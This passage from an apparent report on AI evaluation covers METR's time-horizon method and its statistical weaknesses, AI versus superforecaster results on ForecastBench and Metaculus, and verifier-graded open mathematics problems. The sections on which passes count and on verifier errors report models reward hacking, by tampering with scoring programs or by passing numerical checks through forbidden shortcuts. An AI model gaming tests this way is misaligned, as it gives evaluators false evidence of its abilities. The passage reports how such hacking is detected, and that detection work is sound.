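The model then attempts the same tasks inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. METR uses a small separate set of tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time, and records each run as a pass or a failure.

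The third step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. This is the item response formula with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. A higher *a* means a more capable model, and a higher *b* means its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. METR fits *a* and *b* separately for each model. Many tasks are variants of one another, so it gives less weight to tasks from large families. A task from a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

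The last step is to calculate the horizons. Suppose a model has *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log<sub>2</sub> *t* = 4.2/0.6 = 7, and *t* is 128 minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.39, so log<sub>2</sub> *t* = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6 = 4.69, and *t* is about 26 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
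|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 8% |

GPT-5 was close to this example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is roughly five times the second, which is typical of the models that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) studied when they introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

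At a 99% success rate, the model in the example would have a horizon of 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

### How to read a two-hour horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

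The people METR times are also new to the material, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. Someone who already knows the code base may finish a two-hour task much faster. The tasks are more structured than most paid work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on less structured tasks.

A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to solve 50% of two-hour tasks, partly because it reliably solves some and fails others, and partly because its results on the rest vary between runs. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so that METR's curve would predict if the runs were independent.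 Running a model ten more times on the same tasks would therefore add much less information than testing it on ten new tasks.

The horizon also depends on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of 50 to just over 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

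The measure failed for video. Models could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but the time a person needed was a poor guide to which questions the models would get wrong. A question about a long video can still be easy. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and METR has to check that in each new field.

### How the models reached the end of the suite

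Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was then around 50 minutes. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had data on only a few models.

METR reported in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that most of the tasks behind its estimates took people eight hours or less, that leading models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1, released two months later, raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also removed some flawed tasks and re-estimated older models' time horizons. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year under METR's old trend and about tenfold a year under the new estimate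 for models since 2024.

The larger suite was adequate for only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated. She had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

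The interval is so wide partly because of the 30-hour limit on task length and partly because the suite had few hard tasks. Cotra counts 19 that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same interval. If a model passes about half of 19 tasks that each take 16 hours, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With a slope of *b* = 0.6, a 28% success rate on 16-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about five hours, and a 72% rate implies nearly 50 hours.

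The upper limit of 66 hours relies on extending the curve past the data, because no task in the suite was long enough to test whether the model succeeds half the time at that length. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It used other evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In its evaluation summary, METR (2026) judged that model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on one task, a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. One task and a developer's own account are much weaker evidence than 228 tasks, even if the conclusion is right.

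### Which passes count

A model can also pass a task by reward hacking, such as by tampering with the program that scores the task. METR looks for this in every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. This review is one reason an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take only about a day.

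Reviewers' decisions about which passes count as hacks can change a model's time horizon substantially. Suppose a model passes half of its runs at 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes were hacks. Excluding them lowers its success rate to 40%. With a slope of 0.6, the task length at which it succeeds half the time without cheating is about ten hours, so the published horizon would be 60% too long if reviewers missed the hacks. Rejecting legitimate passes because they were unusual would make the horizon too short.

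Even legitimate passes on a handful of tasks can change the result. The descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When Alexander Barry left them out in a March 2026 note for METR, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. A jump like that on published tasks looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. Barry thought the scores were legitimate because the tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 was good at in general. If he is right, the 40% difference shows how much a horizon near the end of the suite depends on which few long tasks are in it.

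### A better score can lower the estimate

Barry also tested how much the estimates depend on the shape of the curve. In one experiment, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a strong model fails one, perhaps through carelessness, the failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the fitted curve becomes flatter. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Removing the failures on very short tasks allowed a steeper curve and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

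A similar effect explains an error that METR corrected that month. Its software had penalized steep curves, a common precaution against overfitting, and this made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Barry then tried eleven other ways to fit the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. A simple method in which all models share the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Most of the alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons than METR's method did.

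Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that seem longest are more likely than others to be overestimated. He tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

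When Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so they don't depend much on a few very long estimates. He concluded that reasonable changes to the analysis generally keep the results within METR's published confidence intervals. This supports METR's statistics somewhat, but mainly because the intervals are so wide. He also concluded that the choice of tasks matters most, often changing the results by a factor of two in either direction.

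### Is every doubling the same size?

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. These are equal gains in ability only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve *f* that can rise at different rates but never falls:

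$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Each model has its own ability α, while β and *f* are the same for all models. The curve was mostly close to a straight line, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes a few minutes.

With METR's straight line and a slope of 0.6, moving the horizon from three minutes to 30 takes a gain of two logits, and so does moving it from 30 minutes to five hours. But *f* is nearly flat between three and 30 minutes, so a much smaller gain is enough there. The chart therefore exaggerates how much models improved as their horizons passed through that range, which includes GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes.

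The evidence for the flat stretch is good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves on some families of tasks and predicted the results on others, and their best estimates beat a version of METR's method on all twelve measures they used. But the improvement for any one model was mostly within the noise, and it was concentrated among models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the criticism changes the chart's earlier values more than its recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

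They also found that, after rescaling, their ability numbers α matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and much better than their own corrected horizons did. This partly supports METR, whose chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where it's a poor record of task length. But readers need accurate task lengths to know what a model can do.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmark scores generally show only which model is better, because a small step in score could be a huge gain in ability or hardly any. If so, benchmarks can't show whether progress is speeding up. The objection is strong against any claim that ability itself is growing exponentially. It matters less to someone deciding what work to give a model. They can use the fact that models have gone from half-hour tasks to five-hour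 ones without knowing how large a gain in ability that was.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than those in the suite may not follow the straight line either. Beyond 30 hours, the curve could flatten again, which would make a small improvement look large, or it could steepen and hide a large improvement.

### The November 2026 update

METR extended the suite that autumn, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended.

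*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year. A 40-hour working week exceeds Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 and matches the top of her range, which was 15 to about 40 hours. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach a working month about seven months later, and METR will need even longer tasks.

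The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive and many of them might fail. Relying on estimates weakens the link to measured human work that gives the horizon its meaning. By Barry's figures for the older tasks, a task that an expert estimates at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours, or 160.

The effect of errors in estimated task length depends on their pattern. If every estimate is twice the true length, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still right. If longer tasks are overestimated by a larger factor, the doubling time comes out too short. Suppose the leading horizon seems to rise from five hours to 40 in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the five-hour tasks are estimated correctly but the 40-hour tasks really take 20, there were only two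 doublings, of six months each.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The results suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

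The reanalysis also accounted for people who failed. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so if slow workers tend to give up, a task looks shorter than it is. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of Barry's corrections lowered them. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for another possible bias and asked METR for the data to do so. If METR gave the harder tasks to better people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the estimate.

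### Work that a program can't mark

Developers can train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can score, so models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics. This is harder when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction. METR's older tasks were all scored automatically, so the time horizon could rise quickly without providing much evidence about models' ability to do work that is harder to score.

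Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than what METR would need to use a design, since none of the designs was good enough for that. A verdict like "borderline" can't be plotted on a chart measured in hours. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The suite has too few of them to show how fast models are improving.

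Some evidence from inside the AI companies suggests that the gap extends to everyday work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

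Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. First, METR hadn't measured the horizons on its side of the comparison. They were converted into hours from another index of AI ability, so part of the gap may be conversion error. Second, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that the model fails for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear or impossible request. In the example with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, suppose that the model is bound to fail one task in ten at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must then succeed on 89% of the others. Its 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to 12, while its 50% horizon falls only from 128 minutes to 99. If it were bound to fail one task in five, it would have no 80% horizon, however able it was.

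These two weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is far larger than the differences Barry found between ways of fitting the curve, and it is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messy tasks. When a model fails on a muddled request, the employee still loses time, whoever is to blame. METR's horizon is an estimate of what a model can do with a well-specified task, whereas much office work involves finding out what the task is.

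## Can forecasts of events that have not happened serve as a lasting test?

Forecasting takes judgement, like the tasks that METR finds hard to score, but forecasts can be scored against what happens. A model gives the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire or a rise in inflation, and the organisers wait to see whether it occurs. The outcome can't be in the model's training data because it doesn't exist yet when the model makes its forecast.

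Older forecasting tests used past events that occurred after a model's training cutoff. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForecastBench* that such a test soon becomes useless because newer models have later cutoffs. Published cutoffs can also be wrong, and developers may add newer facts in later stages of training. Web search can also reveal what happened. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested forecasting systems on 400 past questions, using date filters on the search engine and a language model to screen the results. An audit still found later information in about 1.5% of the results that passed the screening.

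### How ForecastBench turns events into scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses only questions whose answers are not yet known and compares AI models with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Every night, a program adds questions from nine sources to a question bank. Four of the sources are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other five are databases, and the program uses templates to write questions about their data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average.

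Every two weeks, the organisers draw a set of questions from the bank. The original sets had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. Current sets have 250 market questions and 250 database questions. The organisers build each set ten days before the forecasts are due but give it to AI teams only 24 hours before, which leaves too little time for people to answer by hand.

On the main leaderboard, entrants are given the market price or the platform's crowd forecast for each market question, taken on the day the organisers built the set. They may also use web search and other tools. Entrants make one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each database question. The database forecasts are for dates from a week to ten years ahead, so some made in 2024 won't have a score until 2034. The program checks every night which questions have an answer. New entrants wait 50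 days to appear on the leaderboard because earlier scores are too noisy.

### The Brier score and its hidden limit

For a forecast *f* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the *Brier score* is

$$(f - o)^2$$

averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

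Zero is the best possible score, but no honest forecaster can expect to reach it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says exactly 70% scores 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. In general, the expected score for an event with true probability *p* is

$$(f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. No forecaster can reduce the second term, because it depends only on how uncertain the event is.

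"True probability" here means the best estimate anyone could make from the information available at the time. A better forecaster might find evidence that everyone else missed and justifiably raise an estimate from 70% to 95%. So nobody knows the lowest possible score on ForecastBench, just as nobody knows the shortest delivery route in some optimisation tasks.

In March 2026 the organisers changed the scale to make it easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the *Brier Index* as

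$$\left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50% on the index, and one who foresees every outcome with certainty scores 100%. The table shows the index a perfect forecaster could expect on a large set of questions that all have the same true probability.

| True probability of each event | Expected Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
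| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 54% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 70% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 86% |

The same index of 70% could therefore mean perfect forecasting on one set of questions and mediocre forecasting on another. The index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they really believe. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that this was also true of the index, then corrected themselves. On a single question, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely maximises the expected index by answering 100%. With ten independent questions, the best answer is very close to the forecaster's real belief, and ForecastBench entrants answer hundreds. The rankings are the same under both scales, because the organisers average the Brier scores before taking the square root.

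### Ranking forecasters who answered different questions

A raw Brier score mostly reflects how hard the questions were. In Murphy's tests, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty, which is a form of linking.

On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.05 on questions where the price scored 0.04, and another scores 0.18 on questions where the price scored 0.20. The second ranks higher despite having the worse raw score, because it did better than the market and the first did slightly worse.

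*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traces the calculation for the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions from their 2024 round that now have answers, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The organisers then add the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The sum is 0.0596, and subtracting its square root from 1 gives an index of 75.6%.

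Database questions have no market price, so the organisers fit a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. Like a Bradley–Terry fit, it can compare two forecasters who share no questions if other forecasters connect them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Their relative positions therefore depended on the models that connected them.

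Dominus reports that, in simulations, the institute's adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But the market adjustment assumes that prices are equally good forecasts from year to year. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, today's entrants are measured against better forecasts than the superforecasters were.

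The published index can also change even if nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August because the average difficulty had risen by 37%, even though their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

This affects how large a gap looks. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, calculated in April that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same absolute gap would make the AI's error only about 33% larger.

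### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In the original study, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200 in July 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters' lead was far too large to be due to chance. Claude's forecasts used market prices, and without them its score was 0.136.

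In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 had the best difficulty-adjusted score of any model, 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The public had fallen from second place to 22nd. By March 2026, the gap between the best model and the superforecasters had narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017, and a straight-line projection had models matching superforecasters in 2027.

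In July 2026, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named entrant had done before.

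If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by luck 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure was 14% to 16%. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. With only 57 market questions on the human side, even a considerable difference could go undetected. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

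It also planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI had caught up.

### Were the superforecasters treated fairly?

Good Judgment replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that AI systems have kept improving while the human predictions date from July 2024. The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The obvious remedy is a new round of human predictions.

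Good Judgment also says the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. This is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that participants could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. But only about eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts as news comes in.

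A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with a crowd puts the model at a disadvantage. The human score comes from the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of its individual members. The complaint is fair for GPT-4.5, but less so for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

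Good Judgment also thinks the questions favour AI. A model can quickly look up years of prices or temperatures, and developers now know the templates for the database questions and can prepare for them. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute accepts that database questions suit language models, so it gives more weight to the result on market questions. However, its preliminary leaderboard, on which seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters, uses only database questions.

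The last objection is that a system could beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected this to happen eventually, given enough entries. If 20 entrants each had an independent 5% chance of beating the score, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. Real entrants answer many of the same questions, often with the same underlying models, so their results are correlated and the chance is lower. Luck could easily decide whether Cassi's system is first or second on market questions, but it's a poor explanation for a gap that narrowed over two years and across several developers.

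### Has anyone beaten the market price?

An entrant can score well on market questions by copying the market price it is given. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. An entrant shows its own forecasting skill on these questions only if its forecasts are more accurate than the price.

Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions that now have answers. The institute had run its own baseline models with and without the market price. Without the price, their typical index was 51.5%, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, their typical index was 68.1%, but copying the price unchanged would have given about 70.9%. So nearly all of these models' success came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

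Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 market questions with answers. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better, by an average of 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the test used the market's price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the price in the instructions. Entrants were not given the newer price, though those with web search could look it up. Against the older price, every entrant's margin would improve by about 0.008 if the average difference applied to each entrant's questions. Cassi's system and the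 superforecasters probably beat the price they were shown. It is unknown whether either result would remain statistically significant after a correction for 527 tests.

Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had already singled them out. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the planned comparison, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was doing so well on largely the same forecasts.

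Two other analyses found little sign that models improve on the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, covers 25 ForecastBench rounds and concludes that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as leading models did. In Murphy's test on past events, none of the four AI systems significantly beat the market on market questions. The best was 2.3 index points ahead, but with 200 questions that lead could be due to chance.

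Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. Rates were cut, but one case is almost no evidence that the superforecasters were more skilled. Measured by squared error, where lower is better, a 100% forecast scored 0 and a 92% forecast scored 0.0064. Without a cut, they would have scored 1 and 0.85.

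A market price is still a useful reference, because every market question has one and it doesn't date from 2024. It may also become harder to beat, since traders can use AI forecasts.

### A tournament with new human forecasts each season

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, keeps the human baseline current in its FutureEval tournaments by having its best forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the AI systems each season. According to the Metaculus overview *AI forecasting in 2026*, people write the questions, which include yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical ones. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions.

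The main result compares a team of Pros with a team of the best AI systems. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Score of the AI team against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
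| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In July 2026 Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", but the 2026 scores no longer support this. The latest gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so either side could be somewhat better.

The individual results are slightly better for people. Four Pros beat every AI system in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies.

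FutureEval and ForecastBench differ in their questions, human forecasters and scoring, but neither now detects a gap between AI and human forecasters. FutureEval is better evidence of parity because both groups answered the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench is better for following many models over several years because it has far more questions and is mostly automated.

### How much room is left above the best forecasters?

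The Forecasting Research Institute is right that ForecastBench isn't saturated, because AI systems may become more accurate than superforecasters, but each further improvement will be harder to detect. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.01, and it takes about 320 independent questions for that difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the second forecaster says 65%, it takes about 1,300 questions.

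Real questions aren't independent, since one financial crisis could decide dozens of them. Many are also too easy. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 95% and the true probability is 98%, a perfect forecaster's expected score is only 0.0009 better than the market's. Questions with less certain outcomes leave more room for skill, but luck also affects their scores more.

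The institute planned to add *quantile questions* in autumn 2026. For example, a forecaster might give a rate that inflation has a 95% chance of staying at or below. A full set of quantiles carries more information than a single probability on a yes-or-no question, so it may distinguish good forecasters from weaker ones with fewer events.

Alexander suggests testing conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are closer to what decision-makers need to know, but if the Democrats lose, the forecast for a Democratic victory can't be checked against an outcome.

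## How can an answer be graded when nobody knows the solution?

Evaluators can grade a forecast once the outcome is known, but an open research problem may go unsolved for decades. For these problems, they have to grade the attempt itself, using programs that test a proposed object, programs that check a formal proof, expert referees, or AI models that screen answers before people read them.

### Objects that are hard to find and easy to test

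A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill a grid with 668 rows and columns, so nobody can find a Hadamard matrix of that size by trying them all. Checking a proposed one is easy, because a computer only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. When an answer is much harder to find than to check, the difference is called a *generator–verifier gap*. A *verifier* is a program that checks a proposed solution without needing a known solution to compare it with.

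Every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems has such a gap and comes with its own verifier, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three accepts only those that are at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on. The set had 50 problems after an expansion in July 2026. In August, Epoch provisionally marked one of them, the 668-row matrix, as solved by AI. Epoch retires problems once they are solved and doesn't give models a percentage score.

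Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, introduced a similar benchmark called HorizonMath. It began with 101 problems and now has 113, of which ten already have known solutions and serve for calibration. Its verifiers make three kinds of check:

- In existence problems, the verifier tests whether an object has every required property. One problem asks for three 10-by-10 Latin squares (grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column) such that laying any two of them over each other produces all 100 possible pairs of symbols.
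- In optimisation problems, the object must also beat the best published result.
- In closed-form problems, which are the most common, the model must find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate as a decimal. The verifier compares the two values, usually to 20 digits.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a bad answer or reject a good one. It can accept a bad answer to a closed-form problem because the unknown number is often the value of an integral, which a program can calculate to 20 digits without finding a formula for it. Wang and colleagues therefore forbid numerical integration, hard-coded decimals and similar shortcuts, and have a language model check each answer for them.

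One configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten of the 113 problems. Another 50 of its answers passed the numerical check but broke the rules, so without the inspection its score would have been about six times as high. The inspecting model can also miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula.

Even a legitimate formula that matches 20 digits isn't proved, but a coincidence is very unlikely. Among 100,000 wrong formulas with evenly spread values, about one would match the first five digits by chance, and practically none would match 20. Wang and colleagues call such formulas strong conjectures until someone proves them. Epoch also accepts strong numerical evidence for some problems. For example, a method that factorises certain huge numbers within a time limit would almost certainly contain a new idea, but a few successes don't prove that it always works.

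Rejecting a good answer is harder to notice. When Epoch expanded its set in July, it withdrew two problems because their verifiers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singularities (points where it isn't smooth). The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing would untie a knot.

Epoch tests its verifiers on variants of each problem that have known solutions, but the solution to the open problem may look quite different. To protect against false acceptances, a mathematician confirms each accepted solution before Epoch counts it, but nobody routinely reviews the answers that a verifier rejects.

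Some of the problems probably have no solution that a verifier could accept. A verifier can confirm that an object exists, but not a proof that no such object exists. An object may also exist but be too large for a computer to check, which is why Epoch later withdrew a third problem. From rough guesses about each problem, Epoch estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% are unsolvable in this sense. In a set of 50, the highest possible score would then be between 30 and 45, so a model that had solved every solvable problem would appear to have stalled well below 50.

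Epoch excluded problems that most mathematicians expected to be impossible, but kept those where mathematicians had no consensus. One problem it kept amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

### Proofs that a computer can follow

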